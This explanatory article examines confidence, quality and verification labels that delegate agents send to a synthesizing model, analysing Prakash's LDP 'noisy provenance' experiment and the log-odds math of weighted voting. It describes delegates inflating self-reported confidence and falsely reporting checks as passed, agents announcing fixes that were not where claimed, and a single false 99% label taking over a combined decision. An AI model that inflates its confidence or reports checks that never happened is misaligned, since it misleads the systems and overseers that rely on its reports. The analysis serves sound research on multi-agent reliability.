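# Confidence and verification labels in multi-agent synthesis: when they help the combining model and when they mislead it

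## What a synthesizing model is told about its delegates

A multi-agent system divides a task among several AI agents, usually language models with access to tools such as web search. Each agent given part of the task is a *delegate*, and the model that combines their answers into a final one is the *synthesizer*. The synthesizer rarely has the time or tools to redo the delegates' work, so it relies on their answers and any information the system sends with them. This may be a number for how confident a delegate is, a score for how good the delegate generally is, or a note that somebody checked the answer.

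Suppose a company asks its system whether it can leave a supplier contract before the end of the year without paying a penalty. One delegate reads the contract and answers yes, another reads a later amendment and answers no, and a third searches old correspondence and answers yes. The synthesizer has to write a single recommendation. Counting the answers gives two to one for leaving, but ignores that the amendment may override the contract and that the correspondence may be older than both. The weight the "no" deserves depends on its source, how confident the delegate had reason to be, and whether anyone checked the answer against the signed document.

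Synthesizers sometimes weigh answers this way. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives an example in which three agents looked for a line of dialogue in a video. One failed to get the transcript, one found the clip through a web search, and one answered from memory. The synthesizer compared how each had reached its answer before choosing one. It had to find this information in the agents' written attempts, whereas other systems provide it in labelled fields.

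### A sample record

A *provenance record* is the data attached to an answer about who produced it, how, with what confidence and with what checks. The sample below comes from the LLM Delegate Protocol, a message format for AI agents that Prakash (2026) proposed in *LDP*. Suppose it accompanies the "no" in the contract case.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| produced_by | delegate:qwen3-8b | The delegate that wrote the answer, here one that runs Qwen3, an open-weight model, in its version with 8 billion parameters |
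| model_version | qwen3-8b-2026.01 | The exact release of that model |
| payload_mode_used | semantic_frame | The format of the message: named fields instead of free prose |
| confidence: score | 0.84 | An 84% chance that the answer is right |
| confidence: method | self-report | The delegate itself supplied the 0.84 |
| verification: performed | true | Somebody or something ran a check |
| verification: status | passed | The check found no fault |

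The last two rows don't show who ran the check, or whether "passed" applies to the answer or to the figure of 0.84. The example in the released specification, *ldp-protocol 0.2.0*, is even shorter. It gives the confidence as 0.84 and the verification as "true", so the reader can't tell that the number is a self-report. Other designs omit the number. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), for example, uses four fields: the claimed value, the type of source, whether it is verified, and the basis for it.

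Many systems send no such record. More than 150 organizations supported the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* gives each agent a card with a name, a description, a list of skills and optional digital signatures. The field list includes no dedicated field for confidence, quality or verification. Developers can add these labels to a result's free-form metadata, but each developer has to decide what they mean.

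### Kinds of label and origins of a score

The 0.84 in the sample is a *confidence in this answer*, so it applies to one question and should change with the next. When it comes from the delegate, it is *self-reported confidence*, the delegate's statement of how likely its answer is to be right. This is the easiest kind to obtain. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, it arrives through the same text interface as the answer, so a system can get it even from closed models that do not expose their internal probabilities.

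A *general quality score* describes the agent and doesn't change from question to question. Prakash's protocol puts it on an identity card, separate from any particular result. The sample card for a Qwen3 delegate lists 0.85 for reasoning and 0.82 for analysis. The score differs from a delegate's confidence in a particular result, although the two can look alike in a prompt, as 0.85 and 0.84 do. A delegate with a high reasoning score may have found only half of the amendment, while one with a low score may have good reason to be certain because the decisive sentence was on the first page it opened.

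*Verification status* records whether anyone checked an answer or a score, and what the check found. Unlike the other two kinds, it reports an event. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), a later paper on the same protocol, describes the difference between the last two kinds as one between trust in an agent's capability and trust in its outputs.

Scores also differ in where they come from. The delegate may state the score itself, the system that runs the delegates may measure it, for instance from earlier answers whose outcome is known, or a third party such as a testing service may establish it. The system can also measure confidence in a single answer by asking the same delegate the question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026)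 treats this count and the delegate's stated confidence as two separate signals. The count can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a delegate may repeat the same mistake.

A stated score takes almost no effort to produce and is available for every answer. A measured score requires a record of past answers, which a new delegate lacks. A third party's score may be out of date or concern a different skill; a good result in code generation is weak evidence of skill with contracts. Still, measured and third-party scores are both *attested scores*, meaning that someone other than the delegate established them, so the delegate cannot raise them by writing down a bigger number.

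*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record the work of AI agents, similarly ranks an agent's declarations about itself below the surrounding software's logs and below what a human or a model infers afterwards. It rightly treats protection against later changes as a separate matter. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a record after a delegate wrote 0.95 into it, but not whether the delegate had any grounds for that number.

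### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on two properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A delegate can have either property without the other, as three invented delegates show. Each answers ten questions and gets seven right.

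| Delegate | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 100% on six, 25% on four | 6 of 6, 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.93 |
| R | 99% on seven, 90% on three | 7 of 7, 0 of 3 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The fourth column is the expected calibration error, a common measure. It groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

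ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group b − mean confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. For R, the sum is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28, and nearly all of it comes from the three wrong answers.

The last column gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. For Q, the right answer has 100% confidence and the wrong one 25% in 18 pairs, and both have 25% in the other three, so the AUROC is (18 + 1.5) / 21 = 0.93. For P, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

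P is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between its own answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states the general case: a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero and gives right and wrong answers the same score. In practice, a confidence that barely varies can also look well calibrated while carrying no usable information, as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) warns. P's 70% shows how good P is on average, so it is a general quality score rather than a confidence in a particular answer. If all three delegates in the contract case were like P, the synthesizer would see 70% next to each answer and would have to go back to counting how many delegates agree.

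R has the opposite fault. Its scores sort right from wrong without a single error, but only for a reader who has seen enough of R's answers to know that 90% means "wrong". The synthesizer usually gets one answer from each delegate. It has to compare R's 90% with Q's 25% and P's 70% on the same question, and that comparison makes sense only if the three use the scale in the same way. Discrimination lets a reader sort the answers of one delegate; to set the answers of different delegates side by side, the reader needs calibration as well. (Ten answers are far too few to establish either property for a real agent.)

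### Honest noise, inflation and false verification

Scores go wrong in different ways, and it pays to keep them apart.

*Honest noise* is error in a confidence score that does not systematically favour the delegate giving it. Suppose a delegate is right about 70% of the time on questions about contract terms. It reports 66% on one question and 75% on the next. The first is too low and the second too high, and over many answers these errors largely cancel.

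*Inflation* is a confidence or quality score set above what the delegate's record supports. A delegate with the same 70% history that reports 95% on every contract question inflates its score, and averaging does not remove the error because it is always upward. This counts as inflation whether the delegate reports 95% to attract work or because its training left it with a habit of reporting high numbers. In one simulation in Prakash's later paper, the honest delegates claim a quality within 0.02 of the true value, and the inflating ones claim 0.35 to 0.45 too much. A synthesizer could ignore the honest delegates' errors, but the inflated claims can put a poor delegate at the top of the list.

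A *falsely verified label* marks a check as passed when no check supports that result. In the contract case, this would be a record with "performed: true" and "status: passed" although nobody had compared the answer with the amendment. The claim about the check is false, even though the confidence score may be reasonable and the answer may be right. Conversely, an inflated confidence score of 0.95 can appear with an accurate "performed: false", which at least gives the reader a reason to discount the score.

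A single record can also have both faults, such as a confidence score of 0.99 with no basis and a claimed check that never took place. This is worse than an inflated score alone, because a careful synthesizer would be somewhat suspicious of a self-reported 0.99 and look to the verification field for support, where it would find a false report of a check.

### A label is text in a prompt

If an ordinary program combined the three answers, its designer would have to write down a rule, such as adding up the confidence on each side. With 0.70 for each "yes" and 0.84 for the "no", the totals are 1.40 and 0.84, so the company leaves the contract. The rule may be a poor one, since it doesn't take the check into account, but anyone can read it, and it treats 0.84 the same way every time.

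A synthesizer that is a language model has no fixed rule for weighting answers by their confidence scores or verification results. The system puts the question, the answers and the records into one prompt, and the model continues the text. The record may appear as structured data or as a sentence built from a template; Jiao and colleagues use both forms. A confidence score such as 0.84 or the word "passed" affects the output as any other words in the prompt do, through whatever associations the model acquired in training. A developer can add an instruction to count checked answers double, but that instruction is also text in the prompt, and the model may follow it loosely.

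So irrelevant details can change how much weight a model gives a label, while relevant ones may not. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that models rated an identical answer slightly higher when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that the small models it examined did not adjust to a declared accuracy in the way required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. To learn how "0.84, passed" will affect a recommendation about the contract, one has to run the synthesizer with and without the label and compare the decisions.

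This leaves three questions for anyone who designs or relies on such records. Do labels improve the combined decision compared with the bare answers? Why can an inflated score marked as verified lead to a worse decision than no label? What must a verification field record to prevent that?

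## The experiment with a falsely verified confidence label

The most direct evidence on whether labels help comes from one experiment in *LDP*, the March 2026 paper that introduced the LLM Delegate Protocol. Prakash had a synthesizer combine delegates' answers with accurate labels, with no labels, and with a false label on one delegate. The synthesizer made the worst decisions on average with the false label, and Prakash concludes that confidence scores do harm unless somebody verifies them. The experiment supports that conclusion less well than it seems to, partly because it is small and partly because the false label was marked as verified.

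### The protocol and the set-up

Prakash criticizes existing protocols such as A2A for leaving out the properties of the model behind an agent. LDP adds an identity card with more than 20 fields for each delegate, a choice of message formats, sessions that keep the context of a long exchange, provenance records on every result, and security boundaries called trust domains. Prakash built it as a plug-in for JamJet, a system for running AI agents, and asked six research questions about it, four of which involved running models. The other two, on security and recovery from failed messages, used rule-based simulations, whose outcome follows from which fields each protocol has.

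The gains were mostly in speed and token use. On easy tasks, choosing delegates by their identity cards cut the response time from 34.8 to 2.9 seconds, and a structured message format used 37% fewer tokens than plain text. The answers did not get better. Over 30 tasks, the average score was 6.80 out of 10 with identity cards, 7.43 with skill names alone and 6.95 with delegates picked at random, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

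The provenance experiment (the third research question, "RQ3" in the paper) used three open-weight models as delegates, all running on a single Apple computer:

| Delegate | Quality on its card | Speciality | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3:8b | 0.85 | Reasoning and analysis | 5 s |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 0.80 | Code | 4 s |
| llama3.2:3b | 0.55 | Quick classification and extraction | 1 s |

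Prakash assigned the quality figures from what was known about the models and did not measure them for the study. All three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Each of the 15 tasks required the synthesizer to combine three delegates' opinions. In the first condition it received accurate provenance records, and in the second it received none. In the third, which Prakash calls "noisy provenance", he raised one delegate's confidence to 0.99 and marked it as verified. The name is unfortunate, since he inflated the confidence and falsely reported a check rather than adding random error.

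A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded the results. It gave each output 1 to 10 points for quality (meaning clarity and usefulness), for correctness and for completeness, and Prakash combined the three:

overall score = 0.3 × quality + 0.4 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness

This formula penalizes well-written mistakes lightly. A clear, thorough but wrong recommendation, graded 2 for correctness and 9 on the other two measures, would get 6.2 overall. If a label affected only correctness, a 2.5-point fall in that grade would lower the overall score by one point. Prakash does not report the three grades separately for this experiment, so a reader can't tell whether the false label produced wrong decisions or merely worse prose.

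Prakash also omits details that matter as much, including which model did the synthesis and which delegate received the 0.99. If that delegate was the Llama model, the false label promoted the weakest of the three. If it was qwen3:8b, the label promoted the delegate that the synthesizer should probably have preferred anyway, and would probably have done little harm. Prakash also does not explain how he obtained the "accurate" confidence scores, or whether those records carried their own verification mark.

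### Results and the "provenance paradox"

| Condition | Decision quality | Calibration score | Tokens used in synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | 7.65 ± 1.21 | 9.13 ± 0.83 | 970 |
| No labels | 7.85 ± 1.84 | 9.33 ± 0.72 | 802 |
| One false label ("noisy") | 6.85 ± 2.66 | 7.87 ± 2.90 | 1,018 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations, which measure how far the scores for single tasks lie from the average.

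Decisions scored highest on average without labels. Compared with no labels, accurate labels lowered the average slightly, by 0.20 points, and used 21% more tokens. The false label lowered it by a full point.

Prakash does not define the calibration score, but the judge probably rated each output once for how well its expressed certainty suited the material. Each task has its own score, so this can't be calibration in the usual sense, which is measured across many answers. The three averages are also exactly what whole-number ratings of 15 tasks would give (137, 140 and 118 points, divided by 15).

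Prakash's explanation is that the synthesizer gave too much weight to the delegate with the false label. This is an inference, because he reports no measure of that weight, such as how often the final answer followed that delegate. It is plausible, though, because other researchers have changed models' verdicts by changing only the labels. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim to check and several pieces of evidence, each labelled as coming from a high-trust or low-trust source. They then swapped the labels and left the evidence unchanged. The swap changed 4 to 23% of the confident verdicts of models from the Qwen3 family, depending on the dataset and the prompt. In one case, raising the label of a single source, a Facebook page, from low to high switched the verdict from "supported" to "refuted",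 with a stated confidence of 0.95 both times.

From the results Prakash derives what he calls the provenance paradox: "provenance is only valuable if verified, but verification adds complexity and cost." The argument behind it has four steps:

1. Accurate labels do not noticeably improve the decision.
2. A false label makes the decision worse than it would be with no labels.
3. So confidence without verification is worse than no confidence signal.
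4. So a protocol that passes on confidence scores should include verification fields, as LDP does.

Even if all four steps held, they would not fully support the "paradox". Its opening words imply that verified provenance is valuable, but no condition in the experiment showed a benefit from labels of any kind. That leaves a familiar trade-off between the harm a check may prevent and the resources it takes to run.

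### How firm the numbers are

Prakash compared accurate labels with no labels using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. He reports p = 0.47, meaning that if the labels had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 47% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

A p-value of 0.47 does not show that accurate labels are useless. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 1.0. A moderate benefit would fit the data, and so would moderate harm. The caption of Prakash's results table describes accurate labels as bringing a "modest quality improvement", but their average is the lower of the two. (The text gets this right and calls the two conditions similar.)

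The claim that made the experiment notable is that the false label did worse than no label. Prakash writes that it lowered quality "significantly", but gives no p-value for this comparison. The published figures are enough for a Welch test, a standard test for two averages whose spreads differ. It divides the difference by its standard error:

t = (7.85 − 6.85) / √(1.84²/15 + 2.66²/15) = 1.00 / 0.835 ≈ 1.2

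With 15 tasks in each condition, this gives p ≈ 0.24. If the false label had no effect, about one experiment in four would show a gap at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the harm runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points, where negative values mean the label helped. The gap is about 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

The experiment is too small to show whether the false label was worse than no label. If the true effect were as large as the observed one, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Raising that chance to four in five would take more than 80 tasks per condition. Prakash acknowledges that the sample is small and that many of the quality differences in the paper are not significant, but the abstract presents the harm from noisy provenance as the most notable finding.

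Because all conditions used the same tasks, a paired test would be a more sensitive way to analyse the data. It subtracts each task's score with the false label from its score without labels and tests the 15 differences, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. This requires the score of every task, or at least the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the paper gives neither. A correlation of about 0.74 or higher would make the one-point gap significant at the usual threshold. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.12.

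The evidence for the wider spread is stronger. The standard deviation is 2.66 with the false label and 1.21 with accurate labels, so the variance, its square, is 4.8 times as large. (Prakash writes "nearly double the variance", which understates it.) An F test, which compares two variances, gives p ≈ 0.006. Compared with the condition without labels, the variance is only 2.1 times as large, and p ≈ 0.18. The F test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and ratings with a ceiling at 10 often don't, so the 0.006 is somewhat too low. Scores in Prakash's routing experiment, which used no false labels, had standard deviations of 3.2 to 3.6. Those tasks were different and some were hard, but by that comparison 2.66 is unremarkable and the 1.21 for accurate labels is unusually low.

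A wide spread together with a lower average suggests that a few tasks went very badly while the rest were fine. For example, an invented set of calibration scores with nine 9s, three 10s, two 2s and one 3 has the published average of 7.87 and standard deviation of 2.90. Twelve tasks at about 8.1 and three at about 1.7 would reproduce the figures for decision quality. Other sets would fit too, but if the real scores were similar to these, the false label left most decisions unaffected and ruined about three.

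We would expect that pattern if Prakash's explanation is right, because a false label can only do damage on tasks where the favoured delegate is wrong and the synthesizer would otherwise have followed another delegate. However, three garbled or truncated outputs would affect the averages in the same way, and we can only distinguish the two explanations by examining the scores and texts of individual tasks. In either case, the average understates the risk to someone who relies on such a system for one important decision.

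The results also depend on a single judge model, and Prakash notes that a second one, or human graders, would make them more trustworthy. The judge received the original task prompt along with the output, but Prakash does not specify whether that prompt contained the labels. If it did, the false "verified" may have influenced the grading as well as the synthesis, and might have hidden some of the harm by making a wrong answer look well supported.

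Prakash names a public repository, ldp-research, as the source for the experiments' code and data. The paper's appendices include sample routing tasks and message formats, but no synthesis task and no prompt that contains a label. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

### Two changes at once

More tasks would settle whether the false label did harm, but not which part of it did, because Prakash both raised the favoured delegate's score to 0.99 and added a reported check to its record. Any harm could come from the number, the word "verified", or the combination. It might also come from contrast, if the favoured delegate was the only one with a mark.

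The harm from a false label doesn't show that "confidence without verification is worse than no confidence signal", because the synthesizer saw the 0.99 marked as verified. Prakash didn't test unverified confidence, which would require showing the synthesizer a 0.99 with no verification mark or with a mark saying that nobody had checked it.

By "without verification", Prakash may mean that nobody had really checked the 0.99, whatever the field contained. In that case the sentence describes the experiment correctly, and the lesson is that a system needs real checks. But this reading weakens the last step of his argument, which takes the result as support for LDP's verification fields, because the record that caused the harm had those fields filled in. If anything, the experiment suggests that such a field is a second place to put a false statement, and possibly the more persuasive one.

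The difference between the two readings has become less clear as Prakash has restated the result. The paper's abstract describes the finding as "arguing that confidence metadata is harmful without verification". In another version of the abstract, listed on Sciety, a site for finding and discussing preprints, "arguing" has become "showing". In *LDP Protocol Specification (RFC)*, Prakash (2026) tells developers to treat unverified confidence scores with caution because "empirical evidence shows" that they can degrade decisions. In his later paper on routing, he describes the experiment as one in which unverified confidence scores doubled the variance in quality. A developer who reads only these versions would conclude that a score marked as verified is safe, even though such a score caused the harm in the experiment.

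The specification also shows how easily the false label could arise outside a laboratory. It defines "verified" as meaning that an independent process, such as a second delegate, a rule-based validator or a human reviewer, has checked the result. The field is compulsory, while the confidence score is optional. But the delegate that did the work is also the one that sends the result message with the provenance record inside it. A delegate can thus report an independent check of its own answer, and the recipient gets a "true" that looks the same whether or not anyone looked. (What the field would have to contain to prevent this is a question of design, which a later section takes up.)

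Agents do make such reports without grounds. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a re-check of ten fixes that agents in a working multi-agent system had announced as done. Four failed a check of whether the change was where the agents had said it was. In two of these, the fix existed but in a different file. The third failure depended on which directory was searched. Nobody could reproduce the fourth, because the rule behind it was undocumented. Ten cases from one system are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they show that a "failed" verdict can be as poorly founded as a "passed" one.

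### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment can separate the effects of two changes that were made together by testing every combination of them. Here the factors are the confidence score (honest or inflated) and the verification mark (absent, true or false). In each task, the label changes for only one delegate, the target. The other two always have honest scores and no marks.

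| Target's score | No mark | True mark (the real result of a real check) | False mark ("passed", with no check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Baseline with a plain score | Score and check both sound | Only the mark is false |
| Inflated to 0.99 | Only the score is false | Score too high, check sound | Both false, as in Prakash's "noisy" condition |

The experiment should include two conditions besides these six. One would have no labels, because the original claim is about doing worse than with no labels. The other would pair the inflated score with an accurate "performed: false", the case where a verification field is supposed to protect the reader.

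The effect of inflation alone is the difference between the two rows in the column without a mark. The effect of a false mark alone appears in the row with the honest score, as the difference between having the mark and not having it. Whether the two make each other worse is the interaction. With Q as the share of right decisions,

interaction = [Q(inflated, false mark) − Q(inflated, no mark)] − [Q(honest, false mark) − Q(honest, no mark)]

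Suppose the synthesizer decides correctly in 80% of tasks with an honest score and no mark, in 78% with only the score inflated, in 76% with only a false mark, and in 60% with both. The interaction is (60 − 78) − (76 − 80) = −14 percentage points. Inflation alone would lower accuracy by 2 points and a false mark alone by 4, so most of the 20-point drop would come from combining them. If accuracy were instead 62% with only the score inflated and still 60% with both, the inflated score alone would account for most of the drop. Prakash's experiment can't distinguish these two cases because it tests neither an inflated score without a mark nor a false mark on an honest score.

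True and false marks both use the word "passed", so the synthesizer can't tell them apart, but they differ in which answers receive them. Suppose the target delegate is right on 55 of 100 questions. If every answer carries a false "passed", 45 of the marked answers are wrong. A real check that caught 40 of those 45 and rejected no right answers would put "passed" on 60 answers, 55 of them right, and "failed" on the other 40. The benefit of true marks over false ones therefore depends on both how good the check is and how the synthesizer uses its result, and an experimenter has to report both.

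The swap test by Su and colleagues is a good model for the procedure. They changed only the label and kept every text the same, so each case served as its own comparison. They also had the model always pick its most probable next word, which ruled out random differences in the output. The equivalent for a synthesizer is to generate the delegates' answers once and reuse them in all eight conditions. Prakash does not report whether he did so. Su and colleagues also measured the verdict, the stated confidence and the tendency to search for more evidence separately. Confidence and search reacted to the labels as they should in nearly every comparison, and the fault was in the verdict. A combined score from a judge would have obscured this. If the questions have known answers, an experimenter can count right decisions and needs no judge model for the main result.

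The tasks have to include many on which the delegates disagree. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a related factorial experiment. A model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. The researchers varied how far the peers agreed and whether one of them had a title such as "team leader". When the peers were split, adding the title raised the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. When all six agreed on the same wrong answer, the title raised that share only from 62.9% to 65.0%. A label can add little when the answers already agree, so an experiment with 15 tasks and few disagreements could easily miss the label's effect.

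Qu and colleagues also counted changes for the better and for the worse separately. This matters because a false label will improve some decisions when the labeled delegate happens to be right, and an average over all tasks would offset these against the decisions it makes worse. For the same reason, the labeled delegate should be right in a known proportion of tasks and wrong in the rest. The experiment also needs more than one synthesizer, because the effect can differ between models. In the split condition, the title raised the share of abandoned right answers by 2.7 points for one of Qu and colleagues' four models and by 7.5 for another.

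The experiment doesn't need much computing. Suppose a false mark turns 10% of decisions from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. A paired comparison would then need a little over 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or about 1,700 synthesis runs per model across all eight conditions. Measuring the interaction would take more runs.

Prakash's warning about unverified confidence would gain support if a bare 0.99, with no verification mark, made decisions worse than they are without labels. The case for a verification field depends on whether adding an honest "performed: false" improves them again. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Kwon varied the source, wording and tag of statements in an agent's memory and found that agents ignored a passive "unverified" tag. A stronger instruction may not help either. Su and colleagues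 told models in the prompt that labels should affect their confidence and search but not their verdict, and advised them to ask for more evidence when only low-trust sources were available. With these instructions, the share of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the models declined to commit.

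## A worked calculation of what a label is worth

Prakash's experiment is too small to show what labels are worth, but probability theory gives an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose three delegates answer a yes-or-no question. A is right on 85% of such questions, B on 80% and C on 55%. These are the quality figures from the identity cards in Prakash's experiment, treated here as accuracy rates. The delegates make their mistakes independently, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand.

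### The best weights

A answers yes 85% of the time when yes is right and 15% of the time when no is right, so a yes from A multiplies the odds of yes by 85/15, or 5.67. B's answer similarly shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and C's by 1.22. Because the mistakes are independent, the factors multiply. If A says yes and the other two say no, the odds of yes are 5.67 / (4 × 1.22) = 1.16, a probability of 54%, so the best answer is still yes.

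Adding logarithms does the same job as multiplying factors, which turns the calculation into a vote. Each delegate gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is its share of right answers, and the side with the larger total wins. The weight is the *log-odds* of the delegate being right.

| Delegate | Right answers | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| B | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
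| C | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) is the usual reference for this rule. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem, which Shapley had proved in 1979. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, trace it to a 1961 engineering thesis on building reliable digital systems from unreliable parts. Recent work on combining language models, such as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), uses the same weights.

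A delegate's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a system could attach it once and use it in any group, but the delegate's influence depends on the group. A's weight of 1.73 is more than the combined 1.59 of B and C, so A decides every question and the group is right 85% of the time.

Without labels, the synthesizer can't tell the delegates apart and can do no better than follow the majority, which is right when at least two delegates are:

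0.85 × 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.8395

Perfectly accurate labels therefore raise accuracy from 83.95% to 85%. The gain is small because the two rules differ only when B and C both contradict A, which happens on 14% of questions, and A is right on only 54% of those. A paired experiment would need about 10,000 questions to detect such a gain reliably, so unsurprisingly, 15 tasks showed none.

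### A weak delegate claims 99%

If C's self-reported accuracy is instead 99%, its weight rises from 0.20 to ln(99) = 4.60, more than the combined 3.12 of A and B. The combined answer is then always C's, so accuracy falls to 55%, 29 points worse than ignoring the labels.

How often can this happen before labels do more harm than good? Let f be the share of tasks in which C carries the false 99%, with accurate labels in all the others. Believing the labels gives an accuracy of 85 − 30f, and ignoring them gives 83.95. The two are equal when

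f = (85 − 83.95) / (85 − 55) = 0.035

A synthesizer that accepts every label as true performs better with labels than without them only if fewer than about 3.5% of tasks contain such a false label.

Raising C's label from 55% to 95% lowers accuracy by only one point, but raising it to 96% lowers accuracy by another 29. Up to 58.6%, A still decides alone. Between 58.6% and 95.8%, no delegate outweighs the other two, so the weighted vote is a majority vote. Above 95.8%, C decides alone. C can outweigh the other two because log-odds grow without limit near certainty: the weight is 2.20 at 90%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. If the synthesizer treated every label above 95% as 95%, C's false label would lower accuracy by only one point, but the synthesizer would also undervalue a delegate that really is right 99% of the time.

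Extra delegates limit the damage somewhat. One of Shapley and Grofman's examples has five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, and the best weighted vote 92.7%. If one of the weak voters claims 99% accuracy, the weighted vote follows it unless all four others oppose it, and accuracy falls to 71.6%, 16 points below the simple majority. The weak voter would have to claim about 99.5% to decide every vote alone, which would lower accuracy to 60%.

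### Honest noise

Suppose instead that the delegates misjudge their accuracy without consistently overstating it. A reports 75%, B 80% and C 60%, which gives weights of 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41. No weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the result is again a majority vote, with 83.95% accuracy. Errors as large as ten points therefore lower accuracy by one point compared with perfect labels, and leave it unchanged compared with no labels.

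Honest errors can do more damage than that if they put B well ahead of A, because B then decides alone and accuracy is 80%. But this happens in only a minority of cases when the errors are moderate. Suppose each delegate's report is equally likely to be five points too high or five points too low. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A decides alone in five, a majority vote decides in two, and B decides alone in one. The average accuracy is 84.1%, still slightly better than ignoring the labels. An honest error would have to exceed 40 points to do as much damage as C's false label.

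Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) explain in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* why the rule tolerates such errors. The outcome depends on which groups of voters can outvote the rest, and small changes in the weights usually leave those groups the same. In their example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best weighting lets the 90% expert decide alone and is right 90% of the time, against 82% for a majority vote. They then have a judge who is right only 60% of the time estimate each expert's accuracy from how often the two agree. The judge rates the best expert at 58% and the three weakest at 52%. These estimates are far too low but in the right order, and weights based on them give 89.8% accuracy.

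Inflation can be just as harmless if all the delegates inflate alike, because multiplying all the weights by the same number never changes a vote. If A, B and C all doubled their log-odds, they would claim about 97%, 94% and 60%, and A would still decide every question, though the synthesizer would be too sure of the result. Inflation ruins the decision when some delegates inflate and others don't, and it does the most damage when the weakest delegate inflates most.

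### Equal and unequal delegates

The result is very different for a group with one strong delegate and two weak ones. Let A be right 95% of the time and the other two 55%. The majority is right only 77.3% of the time, because the two weak delegates can outvote the strong one. With correct weights, A decides and accuracy is 95%. If one of the weak delegates claims 99%, accuracy again falls to 55%. But true labels now raise accuracy by 17.7 points over the majority vote, so the break-even share is (95 − 77.3) / (95 − 55), or about 44%.

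| Share of right answers | Majority vote | Correct weights | One weakest delegate claims 99% | Break-even share of false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 80% | 0% |
| 85%, 80%, 55% | 83.95% | 85% | 55% | 3.5% |
| 95%, 55%, 55% | 77.3% | 95% | 55% | 44% |

When three delegates are equally accurate, accurate quality scores don't improve the combined answer, and any false label strong enough to change the result lowers expected accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* proves more generally that a majority vote is optimal for equally accurate agents, and uses this to justify majority voting among several answers from one model.

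A simple majority can match the best weighted vote even when the delegates aren't equally accurate. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* is about when this happens. For three delegates who are all better than chance, it happens if the best one's odds of being right are smaller than the product of the other two's odds. In Shapley and Grofman's example, if three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member should decide alone. If the 55% rises to 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule.

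So the value of labels depends on how unequal the delegates are. Simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues give an idea of typical gains. They drew the accuracies of three experts and a judge uniformly at random between 50% and 100%. Having the judge weight the experts raised the group's accuracy from 84.3% to 88.0%. When most of the accuracies were close to 50%, and therefore close to each other, the group's accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 63.9%.

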